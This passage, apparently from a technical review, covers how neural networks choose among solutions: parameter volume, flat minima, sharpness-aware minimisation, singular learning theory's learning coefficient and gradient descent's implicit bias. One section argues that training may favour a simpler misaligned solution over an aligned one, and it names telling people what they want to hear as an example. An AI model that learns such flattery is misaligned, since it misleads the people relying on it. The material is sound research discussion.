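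It also assumes that training picks solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent and estimates each step from a small batch of examples. For each task they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopped each when it first fit the training data perfectly, and recorded its answers on a fixed set of test inputs. They treated each list of answers as a function and counted how often training found it. Then they estimated how often random parameters that fit the training data would give the same function. They couldn't sample enough random networks to measure this directly, so they used a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

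The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several kinds of network, on tasks that included film reviews and images of digits and clothing. Under random sampling, the probabilities of different functions varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found functions that were among the most probable. Changing the optimiser or the batch size made small but measurable differences. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from how parameters map to functions, not from gradient descent.

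In this experiment, two networks count as the same function if they give the same answers on the test inputs. Those inputs come from the same source as the training data, so a network that uses colour and one that uses shape in the DSprites task would count as one function. The experiment is good evidence that volume helps to explain why networks generalise instead of memorising, but it doesn't show how training chooses between two rules that both generalise on familiar data, such as a shortcut and the intended rule.

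A more direct approach, called "guess and check", does without gradient descent. Researchers draw random parameters repeatedly and keep only the networks that fit the training data. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compares this with gradient descent and illustrates how unlikely a guess is to succeed. A random function fits n yes-or-no examples with probability 1/2^n, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 examples and about 1 in 4 billion for 32. Random networks can be even less likely to fit small training sets, because many of them give the same answer to every input. These experiments are therefore feasible only on tiny tasks. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues found that guessed networks generalised about as well as trained ones on small versions of the MNIST handwritten-digit task.

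*Neural Redshift* (2024) disputes that title. Its experiments reproduced the result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. On this account, ordinary networks also have bad low-loss solutions, but random sampling rarely finds them because of how those networks turn parameters into functions. The sampling distribution matters too, and *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) explicitly includes it in the definition of guess and check, alongside the loss threshold. In the ten-square level, likewise, expressing distance in different units changed which policy filled most of the solution set. A finding that shortcuts take up more volume therefore applies to a particular architecture and way of sampling parameters, and may not hold for others.

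### The case for flat minima

A flatter solution has more low-loss volume around it, and in high dimensions the differences in volume become enormous. If one solution is twice as wide as another in each of 1,000 directions, it has 2^1000, or about 10^301, times the volume.

In *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber linked flatness to simplicity because weights in a flat minimum need less precision and so take fewer bits to describe. If every weight can be off by 0.1 instead of 0.01, describing each one takes about 3.3 fewer bits. Keskar and colleagues (2016) revived the idea when they found that small batches led to flatter solutions that did better on test data.

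Huang and colleagues deliberately produced bad solutions by training networks on correctly labelled data plus some mislabelled examples. These networks still fit the correct training examples but did badly on new ones, and they occupied much less volume than normally trained networks. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found the same with digits and with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set were enough to shrink the volume noticeably. Their smaller volume may explain why ordinary training doesn't find such solutions.

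Solutions that fit mislabelled data are complicated, because the network must learn the general pattern and also a list of arbitrary exceptions. Shortcuts such as relying on colour are simple, so evidence that flat solutions beat those that fit mislabelled data gives us no reason to expect flat solutions to beat shortcuts.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method that Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020 to seek flat solutions on purpose. Instead of lowering the loss at the current parameters w, it tries to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of them. Finding the true maximum would be too slow, so each step uses an approximation:

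1. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w̃ = w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖.
2. Compute the gradient at w̃.
3. Return to w and take an ordinary step with that gradient, w ← w − η∇L(w̃).

SAM often improves test accuracy. Many researchers took this as support for the flat-minima argument, though SAM could work for other reasons. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) reports that SAM also makes networks represent their inputs in fewer dimensions, but that imposing this directly does not improve generalisation on natural data.

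### How well does flatness predict generalisation?

Fan and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found a counterexample, in which the sharper solutions generalised better. They trained one set of networks on 60 handwritten digits and another on all 60,000. They then measured the volume around both kinds of solution in the loss landscape of the 60-digit training set, by moving in 500 random directions until the loss passed a threshold. The networks trained on 60 digits had a larger volume around them, but scored only about 68% on new digits, against 98% for the others.

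They reconcile this with the earlier evidence as follows. Within one landscape, most sharp solutions are bad and the flat ones are decent, so seeking flatness helps. A few sharp solutions are much better than any of the flat ones, but training is unlikely to find them. Adding data makes the flat, mediocre solutions shrink or disappear, until the best remaining ones are the easiest to find. The same should hold for shortcuts. If the training set includes images in which colour and shape disagree and the label follows shape, the colour solution no longer fits the training data, however wide it was before.

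In high dimensions, the method's estimate depends almost entirely on whichever random direction extends furthest. It also counts only the volume that straight lines from the solution can reach. Fan and colleagues argue that the differences between image classifiers are too large for these weaknesses to matter. On simpler tasks, such as modular arithmetic, the ranking sometimes reversed, and the differences were no larger than those between random seeds.

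The arithmetic task also produces "grokking", in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. Fan and colleagues trained networks for 5,000 passes instead of 500 and found that the volume shrank steadily while test accuracy rose. Yet Han and colleagues (2025), who used a different measure of flatness, found that preventing networks from becoming flatter made it harder for them to start generalising. The relationship between flatness and generalisation seems to depend on the kind of flatness measured.

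*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* adds a broader test, using sharpness measures that rescaling the layers does not affect. It compares image classifiers trained from matched starting points, with and without SAM and with and without augmentation (randomly rotating and cropping the training images). On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with neither reached 72% accuracy. Using both raised accuracy to 91%, accuracy on corrupted images from 59% to 71%, and one measure of sharpness from 35 to 4,971. SAM alone raised accuracy to 79% and roughly doubled that sharpness measure. On a harder set of images, SAM alone made the networks slightly flatter, so the increase in sharpness isn't universal.

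Part of this increase may come from the networks' confidence. With the usual classification loss, the curvature with respect to a yes-or-no network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. That is 0.09 at 90% confidence and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so a network that fits every training image with near-total confidence will look flat for this reason alone. The plain ResNet-18 classified essentially all its training images correctly, compared with about 98% for the one trained with both techniques. Even so, the flattest network was the worst, which is a problem for using flatness as a sign of quality.

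Other recent work still links flatness to better generalisation. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) argues mathematically that augmentation flattens the loss around a solution and narrows the gap between training and test performance. *Rényi Sharpness* presents its new measure as a strong predictor of generalisation. Fan and colleagues found that SAM produced solutions with more volume and modestly better accuracy. The disagreement is partly about how to measure flatness and partly about which solutions to compare. Flatness tends to predict generalisation well when researchers vary the optimiser or batch size and hold the data fixed, but less well when they vary the amount of data or add augmentation.

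### From flat to safe

We can test whether flatness would favour the intended rule over a shortcut using a network that computes u1·v1·x1 + u2·v2·x2. Every training example has x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and a correct output of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The network can produce the correct output from either input alone, but x2 has a stronger signal because it is twice as large.

The flattest solution that uses only the weak cue is u1 = v1 = 1, with the other weights at zero, and its sharpness is 2. The flattest one that uses only the strong cue has u2 = v2 ≈ 0.71 and a sharpness of 4. No mixture is flatter than the weak cue alone, so a method that found the flattest solution would use only the weak cue. This is the intended solution if the strong cue is the shortcut, and the unintended one if the weak cue is. The training loss is identical in both cases, so we cannot determine from its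 shape which cue is the shortcut.

Ordinary training does not necessarily find the flattest solution either. If all four weights start at 0.01 and the steps are very small, gradient descent ends near the sharper of the two solutions, with about 99% of the output coming from the strong cue.

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, prove related results about SAM for networks of this form, trained as classifiers. With a single training example, gradient descent comes to rely on the strongest cue. One variant of SAM, which shifts every parameter by the same amount ρ, can instead come to rely on a weaker one. For example, if ρ = 1 and both layers start at 1.5 for the weak cue and 0.5 for the strong one, the network's reliance on the strong cue shrinks to zero while its reliance on the weak cue keeps growing. Standard SAM favours the same cues as gradient descent in the long run,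 provided the loss goes to zero, but it can rely on weaker cues first and shift to stronger ones later. Stopping training earlier can therefore change which cue the network uses. In a one-layer model, SAM and gradient descent end up favouring the same solution.

In larger networks, SAM does seem to help with neglected cues. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) trained classifiers on images with two correlated cues, one easier to learn than the other. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal representation, using images in which the cues were no longer correlated. On celebrity photographs, the probe's error on the harder cue fell from 20.9% with ordinary training to 15.1% with SAM, and on composite images of an object and a digit it fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. For birds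 on land or water backgrounds, it fell from 21.8% to 19.7%, a drop about the size of the variation between runs.

Springer and colleagues attribute SAM's benefit to two effects on training updates rather than to flatness. In a small network where they could separate the easy cue from the harder one exactly, they found that SAM's uphill step reduces the influence of what the network has already learned well. As a result, examples that the easy cue already handles count for more in the next update, and the harder cue gets larger updates. When they imposed these two effects directly, without SAM, they matched its benefit.

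The bird pictures also suggest that a shortcut isn't always the simpler cue. The background was the harder cue for these networks, which had already been trained on a large collection of photographs, even though researchers usually treat it as the shortcut. How easy a cue is may depend on what a network has learned before.

A low probe error means that a network's representation contains a cue, but the network's answers may still rely on the other cue. To benefit from the cue, Springer and colleagues retrained the final layer on data suited to the new task. Developers who want to do the same must already know which cue they want and have some examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

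## When does singular learning theory predict that a simpler wrong solution wins?

Sumio Watanabe has developed singular learning theory over more than two decades. Unlike the measures of flatness and volume discussed so far, it provides a formula for weighing simplicity against a better fit, along with its own measure of simplicity. We can use the formula to work out when a simple solution beats a more accurate one, and for how long.

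The theory describes Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of searching for a single best one. The distribution before any data arrive is called the prior. After n examples, Bayesian learning multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability that the setting gave to the data, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. A region of parameter space can have a large share of the posterior because its settings predict the data well or because it contains many settings.

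The loss in this theory is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer and log is the natural logarithm. Classifiers and language models are usually trained on this loss. A setting with average loss L on n examples gets a weight of e^(−nL), so a small difference in loss matters more as n grows.

### Measuring simplicity by volume

Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at parameters w exceeds the lowest achievable loss. We want to know the volume of parameter space where K(w) is below a small tolerance ε, and how fast that volume shrinks as ε does.

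Levine gives two small examples. In the first, a single parameter w lies between −1 and 1, and K = w². The near-optimal settings are those within √ε of zero, so they fill a length of 2√ε. Making the tolerance ε 100 times smaller makes this length 10 times smaller.

In the second, two parameters a and b each lie between −1 and 1, and K = a²b². K is at most ε whenever the product ab is within √ε of zero, which is true along both axes and in a thin band around them. This cross-shaped region has area 4√ε·(1 + ½log(1/ε)), so it shrinks roughly as ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε). An ordinary bowl with two parameters, such as K = a² + b², has a near-optimal area of πε, which shrinks faster. At ε = 0.0001, the bowl's near-optimal settings take up 0.008% of the square and the cross 5.6%, about 700 times as much. Apart from a factor of one half, a²b² is the loss of the earlier two-weight network when the correct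 output is always 0. That loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other.

For a wide class of models, the near-optimal volume around a solution has the form

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

when ε is small. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a measure of complexity for deep networks. The whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. To get the LLC of one particular solution, we count only the settings in a small ball around it, chosen so that none of them has a lower loss than the solution itself.

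The single parameter with K = w² has λ = ½ and m = 1, and the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2 at its centre. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, so twice the LLC acts as an effective number of parameters. The loss w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum and λ = ¼, which is between the ½ contributed by a direction with ordinary curvature and the 0 contributed by a completely flat one. A low LLC means that many parameter settings are near-optimal, which is what the theory means by a simple solution.

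Since the LLC is an exponent, a change of units doesn't affect it. Measuring w in tenths multiplies every volume by a constant, which changes c but not λ. On the curve w1·w2 = 1, for example, the LLC is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the second point is about 50 times as sharp. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, proves more generally that the LLC doesn't depend on the prior and isn't changed by any smooth, reversible relabelling of the parameters that is analytic (expressible as a power series). The objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against sharpness therefore doesn't apply to the LLC.

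However, solutions that differ in sharpness can have the same LLC. In the earlier network with a weak and a strong cue, the flattest solution for the strong cue was twice as sharp as the flattest one for the weak cue. Both have an LLC of ½ because the loss around each curves upwards in only one direction, so the LLC is no reason to expect one solution over the other.

### The price of complexity

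To compare regions of parameter space, the theory uses the free energy of a region U,

F(U) = −log ∫ e^(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over U, L_n is the average loss on the n examples, and φ is the prior. The integral is the region's total weight before rescaling, so a lower free energy means a larger share of the posterior. Lowering it by 1 multiplies that share by e, or about 2.7.

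Watanabe's free-energy formula says how this quantity grows with n. If w* is the best solution in U, then

F(U) = n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

The first term is the total loss of the best solution over all n examples. It grows in proportion to n, so even a tiny difference in average loss outweighs the other terms once n is large enough.

The second term is a penalty for complexity, and it follows from the volumes. A setting whose loss exceeds the best by K has its weight multiplied by about e^(−nK). Settings with K far above 1/n therefore contribute almost nothing, and the region's weight comes from the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives the second and third terms, λ·log n and −(m−1)·log log n. For an ordinary bowl with d parameters, the penalty is (d/2)·log n, or half of log n per parameter.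 A network with many flat directions has a smaller penalty than its number of parameters would suggest.

The third term lowers the free energy slightly. With a million examples, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6, so raising the multiplicity from 1 to 2 lowers the free energy by 2.6.

The remainder includes the effects of the prior and the constant c. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves a similar formula with regret (the shortfall in reward) in place of loss, and notes that such terms can matter a great deal when n is small.

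### When the worse fit wins

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the formula to a choice between two solutions. One is simple but misaligned, meaning that it doesn't do what its designers want, and has a slightly higher loss. The other is aligned, more complex and more accurate. Suppose that the third terms and the remainders cancel. Subtracting one free energy from the other then gives

log-odds of the simple solution = (LLC gap)·log n − (loss gap)·n,

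with both gaps counted as positive numbers. The simple solution holds the larger share of the posterior as long as

n / log n < (LLC gap) / (loss gap).

For example, if the loss gap is 0.001 and the LLC gap is 100 (which corresponds to 200 parameters in an ordinary model), the right-hand side is 100,000, and n/log n reaches that value when n is about 1.4 million.

| Examples (n) | Advantage in simplicity (100·log n) | Disadvantage in fit (0.001·n) | Odds |
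|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 921 | 10 | 10^396 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 100,000 | 1,151 | 100 | 10^457 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 1,000,000 | 1,382 | 1,000 | 10^166 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 1,416,000 | 1,416 | 1,416 | about even |
| 2,000,000 | 1,451 | 2,000 | 10^238 to 1 for the accurate solution |

Up to 100,000 examples, more data increases the simple but wrong solution's lead, because its advantage in simplicity grows faster than its disadvantage in fit. After that the lead shrinks, and near the crossover the relative probabilities change abruptly. With 1% more data than the crossover requires, the accurate solution is about 500,000 times as probable as the simple one. A developer who watched the posterior as the data grew would see almost no sign of the accurate solution until very near the crossover.

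The loss gap depends on how often the two rules disagree on the training data. A gap of 0.001 could arise if the simple rule fails on one example in a thousand and each failure adds one unit of loss. If the developers collect data in which the simple rule fails on one example in a hundred, and the LLCs stay the same, the crossover falls from 1.4 million examples to about 117,000.

The prediction here doesn't depend heavily on the assumption that the remainders cancel. Suppose the simple solution is also twice as wide as the accurate one in each of 200 directions. Its volume is then 2^200 times larger, which adds 139 to its log-odds but delays the crossover by only about 10%. With smaller gaps or less data, the same increase could determine which solution wins.

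### When both fit equally well

If both solutions fit the data equally well, the loss gap is zero, so more data never shifts the preference to the more complex solution. Instead, the odds on the simpler solution grow roughly as n, the number of training examples, raised to the power of the LLC gap. With a gap of 100, ten times as much data multiplies the odds by about 10^100.

When a shortcut agrees with the intended rule on every training input, more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for whichever rule is simpler.

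Jin, an economist, illustrates the tie with a person explaining her unsuccessful career. She may have no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or she may have some ability that her circumstances exactly cancel out. Both explanations fit perfectly. In Jin's model, the first requires only ability to be exactly zero, and the settings that nearly satisfy it form a strip. The second requires both ability and circumstances to take exact values, and the settings that nearly satisfy it form a disc.

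After n observations, the strip's width and the disc's radius are both proportional to 1/√n, so the strip's area shrinks as n^(−1/2) and the disc's as n^(−1). The LLCs are therefore ½ and 1, and the odds on the first explanation grow as √n, which is a factor of 100 after 10,000 observations and 1,000 after a million. The person comes to blame herself, although her data don't favour that explanation. She would make different decisions if she believed the other explanation, because it implies that a change of circumstances would affect her results.

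Jin proves that in such cases the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the lowest LLC, for any smooth, positive prior. *Patterning* (2026) likewise describes the LLC as determining which of several algorithms with equal loss the posterior favours. But this concentration may take a lot of data. If the LLC gap is only ½ and the prior favours the more complex solution by 1,000 to 1, the two solutions become equally probable only after about a million examples.

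"Simpler" also has a slightly unusual meaning here, because Jin shows that the LLC depends on both how many conditions a solution must satisfy and how exactly it must satisfy them. A condition contributes ½ if the loss rises with the square of the error, but only 1/6 if it rises with the sixth power. A solution with two of these looser conditions has an LLC of 1/3, so it beats a solution with one ordinary condition, which has an LLC of ½. An intended rule with many parts could therefore still have a low LLC if small errors in each part raised the loss very little.

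A few examples on which the two rules give different answers may be enough to break a tie. With a million examples and an LLC gap of 100, the simpler rule leads by about 1,382 in log-odds. If each counterexample adds five units to its loss, about 280 of them, or 0.03% of the data, cancel the lead. However, the counterexamples also introduce a third solution, which follows the simpler rule and memorises the exceptions. The intended rule must beat this solution too, and may fail to because there are so few exceptions to memorise.

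### A simple solution that generalises better

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the simple solution is the better one, unlike in the examples so far. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a task that Raventós and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each training sequence has 16 pairs of an input x, a list of eight numbers, and an output y, a weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. The weights stay the same throughout a sequence, so the network can work them out from the earlier pairs and use them to predict the next output.

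The weights for each sequence come from a fixed pool of M lists, or "tasks". A model can predict well using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights from the pairs seen so far. This works about as well on a new task as on one from the pool. The model can also memorise all M tasks and average them, giving more influence to those that match the earlier pairs. For any finite pool, averaging gives the lowest possible training loss, but it does badly on tasks outside the pool.

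Carroll and colleagues reasoned that a larger pool should narrow the loss gap between the two solutions and make memorising more complex because there is more to store. With a small pool, memorising has both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so the network should go straight to it. With a medium pool, the network should approach ridge regression first and memorise later. With a very large pool, it should reach ridge regression and stay there for any realistic length of training.

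They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters on pools ranging from a single task to 32,768, and with a new task for every sequence. For pools of 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network memorised the pool. Networks trained on 362 or more tasks ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between.

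The estimated LLCs mostly fit this explanation. For networks that memorised, the LLC rose with the size of the pool and exceeded that of ridge regression at about the pool size where the detour first appeared. But above 32 tasks the LLC levelled off, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that these networks may have only partially memorised their pools.

A developer who wanted the network to handle new tasks would have done better to stop training early. The training data favoured the memorising solution, while the bias towards simplicity temporarily produced the useful one. The formula that describes a simple, misaligned solution delaying an aligned one also describes this case, in which a simple, general solution delayed a narrow one.

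For any finite pool, the formula predicts that memorising eventually wins, but networks trained on large pools never switched from ridge regression to memorising. Carroll and colleagues mention limited capacity, too little training and the network losing its ability to change as possible reasons. Another possible reason is that gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning, which the next section discusses. The formula describes what happens as the number of examples grows, while the experiment follows a network over training steps, and Carroll and colleagues present the parallel between the two as a hypothesis.

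*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) gives some further support to a Bayesian description. Its Bayesian model of the choice between memorising and generalising closely matched transformers' predictions, explaining 97% of the variance on the regression task. But the researchers fitted the model's three free parameters to the transformers' outputs, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The match also doesn't show that the LLC is the right measure of complexity.

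*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) explains the same detour without two competing solutions. Turnbull and Simon studied kernel regression, which combines a fixed set of features and has no separate minima to move between. As the data grew, it learned first the average of the tasks in the pool, then an approximation to ridge regression, and finally the details needed to memorise individual tasks. On their account, the general solution is roughly the memorising solution without its more complicated terms, so a network that generalises has not finished learning to memorise.

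Their account predicts that whether networks memorise a pool of tasks depends on how closely the pool resembles a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, not on how many tasks it contains. When they removed the tasks' finer statistical differences from a Gaussian but kept the number of tasks the same, transformers took much longer to memorise them. In both accounts, networks learn simple things first. The accounts differ on whether the geometry around two distinct solutions is needed to explain this, and the kernel result suggests that it isn't needed, at least for this task.

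Grokking goes in the opposite direction, from memorising to generalising. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, treat it as a case where two solutions have nearly equal loss and the one with the lower LLC should win. They trained a small network with 100 random seeds on addition modulo 53, where sums wrap round to 0 at 53. The estimated LLC rose and then fell as accuracy on new sums increased sharply, while training accuracy hardly changed.

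Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC, but these don't establish that the generalising solution is the simpler one. For the network in this experiment, which has 1,024 hidden neurons, the formulas give 80,896 for generalising and at most 27,136 for memorising, although a simpler solution should have a lower LLC. The two numbers aren't comparable, because only the memorising formula holds the network's first layer fixed. Cullen and colleagues also warn that the generalising formula may be too high for networks that training produces. The evidence for their view is therefore the measured fall in the LLC.

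After accuracy levelled off, the LLC kept falling while the average curvature began to rise. A network can have fewer directions that matter and yet be more sensitive to changes along each of them. This may partly explain why Fan and colleagues found that the volume around a grokking network shrank as the network learned to generalise, since volume at a fixed tolerance depends on the constant c as well as the exponent.

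### Simple need not mean intended

Levine points out that the theory does not imply that the selected solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut. It does link a low LLC to good predictions, because the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new examples is about λ/n, or 0.01 for an LLC of 100 and 10,000 training examples. But like the guarantee of Valle Pérez and colleagues, this result applies only to examples from the same source as the training data, and a shortcut may even do better on those than the intended rule if it is simpler.

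The ten-square level shows another way the LLC can fail to identify the solution that training finds. In that level, the units of distance determined which policy gradient descent learned. The LLC cannot explain this result, because changing the units only relabels the parameters and so leaves every LLC unchanged. This invariance is also why the objection to sharpness does not apply to the LLC.

The free-energy formula assumes that the examples come independently from one fixed source and that n grows while the network stays the same size. It does not bound the remainder at any particular n. In practice, developers train large networks in stages on different data, and n may not be large enough for the formula to be accurate.

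The LLC gap is also hard to work out. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, notes that exact values are available only for special cases, and derives upper limits on the LLC for a broader class of small networks. An upper limit for each of two solutions doesn't tell us which has the lower LLC. For larger networks, researchers rely on estimates from sampling (discussed in a later section). Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, prove under certain assumptions that such estimates are insensitive to the weaker patterns in the data. This could seriously hinder comparisons between an intended rule and a shortcut, since the two may differ only in rare cases.

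### Are human values too complex to win?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think the trade-off may work against attempts to give AI systems human values. To follow those values, a network may have to represent many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A rule of thumb that gives acceptable answers on most training inputs could need far fewer effective parameters.

They imagine developers who write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, which together single out one ideal way to behave. In their example, this behaviour has the lowest possible loss, so the objective is faultless. With finite data, the posterior may still favour a simpler approximation. If gradient descent behaves similarly, training could find that approximation and perhaps stay there. They add that developers often compress networks to run on phones or robots, giving up some accuracy for simplicity,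 which would also favour the simpler approximation.

The argument is most worrying when the cases that separate the two solutions are rare. Suppose the rule of thumb goes wrong on one training example in 100 million, each error adds one unit of loss, and its LLC is 100 lower than the ideal solution's. The ideal solution then needs about 260 billion examples to win. If the training data contain no such cases, the rule of thumb wins however many examples there are.

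Both the direction and the size of the effect depend on the difference in LLC between the aligned network and its nearest misaligned alternative, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues don't estimate. A full description of human values is plausibly long, but the difference in LLC could be much smaller than that length suggests. A language model has to represent a great deal about what people value in order to predict what they write. If both networks contain this knowledge, the complexity it adds largely cancels out, leaving the difference in complexity between using it one way and using it another.

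Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* includes a related reply in its survey of reasons for optimism. One reason is that training on human text may teach a model what its designers want before it develops goals of its own. Another is that developers don't have to instil a complete set of values, because corrigibility (accepting correction from people) may be an easier target. If so, the intended solution would be simpler than the argument assumes. But it would still have to compete with anything simpler that fits almost as well, such as telling people what they want to hear.

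Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also use the history of the steam engine to argue that developers need a theory of this kind, even if methods found by trial and error have worked so far. Engineers built the first engines by tinkering, but as pressures and temperatures rose, accidents became more serious and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The researchers expect advanced AI systems likewise to operate far from their training conditions. That is a reason to want a theory of how networks generalise, but to fill that role, singular learning theory would have to predict what networks do under such conditions.

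## Which solution does gradient descent reach, and why?

Singular learning theory describes a learner that weighs every parameter setting at once. Gradient descent follows one path from one setting, so its result also depends on its starting point, its step size and which patterns it learns first. Researchers call the optimiser's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss its implicit bias, because the loss doesn't specify it.

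### Two cues that are always right

Suppose the correct answer y is always 1 or −1, and a network with no hidden layer receives two inputs, x1 = y and x2 = 3y. It outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2. The weights (1, 0) use only the first input and (0, ⅓) only the second. Both fit perfectly, as does every other point on the line w1 + 3w2 = 1. The loss is ½(w1 + 3w2 − 1)².

The gradient is (w1 + 3w2 − 1)·(1, 3), so each step moves the second weight three times as far as the first. From (0, 0), gradient descent can only reach multiples of (1, 3), and the only one that fits the training data is (0.1, 0.3). On the input (1, −3) the two cues disagree, and the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The network follows the second cue because its input values are larger, although both cues were equally valid in training. On training inputs the second cue contributes nine times as much to the output as the first, because its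 weight is three times as large and is multiplied by an input three times as large.

Ranade and Sahai (2026) state the general rule in *The Fourth Quadrant*. When a model has more weights than examples and is trained on squared error, gradient descent from zero with small enough steps finds the solution that fits the training data with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights are always a weighted sum of those inputs too.

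A different starting point can reverse the outcome. A network that starts at (0.6, −0.2) initially outputs zero on every training input, just like one that starts at (0, 0). But it ends at (0.7, 0.1), where it outputs 0.4 on the conflicting input and so follows the first cue.

### Which minima are stable?

Near a minimum, the loss is approximately ½Sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and S is the curvature, or sharpness. One step of gradient descent with step size η turns x into (1 − ηS)x. If S is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side, so a minimum is stable only if its sharpness is below 2/η.

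Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1. With a step size of 0.09, the limit is 22.2 and gradient descent converges. Raising the step size to 0.11 lowers the limit to 18.2, and the distance from the minimum along the steep direction then grows by 20% with every step.

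The step size therefore rules out some solutions, but this often makes no difference to behaviour. In the two-weight network, for example, a step size of 0.1 rules out (10, 0.1) and allows (1, 1), but both compute the same function.

The step size does matter for the earlier network with a weak cue and a strong cue. Its flattest solutions have a sharpness of 2 if they use only the weak cue and 4 if they use only the strong cue. If the weak cue supplies a fraction p of the output, the sharpness is at least 4 − 2p. Starting from weights of 0.01, training with very small steps led to a solution that took about 99% of its output from the strong cue. With a step size of 0.6, the sharpness limit is 3.33, so training can settle only where the weak cue supplies at least a third of the output. From the same starting weights, the output swings above and below the correct value, and the weak cue grows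 with each pair of swings until it supplies a little over a third. With a step size of 0.8, the limit is 2.5, so any solution where training settles takes at least three quarters of its output from the weak cue, and the network follows that cue when the two conflict.

A large step can also lead to a useful solution that doesn't fit the training data. In one case of Ranade and Sahai's simplified problem, a single training example has one informative input of 10, about 1,000 distracting inputs of size 1, and a correct answer of 1. According to their formulas, one step from zero that fits this example exactly gives a squared error of 0.83 on new examples, compared with 1 for always answering 0. After a step ten times as large, the model outputs 10 on the training example instead of 1, but its error on new examples falls to 0.09. The exact fit relies mostly on the distracting inputs and gives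 the informative one only an eleventh of the weight it needs. The larger step brings that weight close to its correct value, and the distracting inputs largely cancel out on new examples. This works only if training uses each example once, because repeating such a step on the same example would make the weights diverge.

### Training at the edge of stability

The stability limit matters because training tends to move networks into sharply curved regions. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, the sharpness kept rising, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. In a VGG image classifier trained with steps small enough to approximate a continuous path, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Ordinary gradient descent would need a step size under about 0.0009 to stay below the limit throughout.

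With more practical step sizes, the sharpness climbs to 2/η and hovers there. The parameters bounce from side to side along the steepest direction, and the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. The researchers call this regime the edge of stability. In one run they used a step size of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off at about 200, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately rose again and stopped at the new limit of about 300, so the larger steps had been holding it down.

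Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the bouncing does not make training diverge. At a distance x from the middle of the valley, along its steepest direction, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x²∇S, where S is now the sharpness. Each step therefore also moves the parameters towards lower sharpness, and this effect is stronger when the swings are larger. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the swings grow until they push it back below that value, and then they shrink.

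Averaging over the swings gives a smooth path, which the researchers call a central flow:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. If only one direction is at the limit, there is just one value of σ² that keeps the sharpness at 2/η:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖².

The numerator measures how strongly ordinary descent would increase the sharpness. Substituting this value into the first equation removes the part of the gradient that would increase the sharpness. The averaged path is therefore ordinary descent confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Changing the step size changes both the speed of training and the region it can explore, so it can change the solution.

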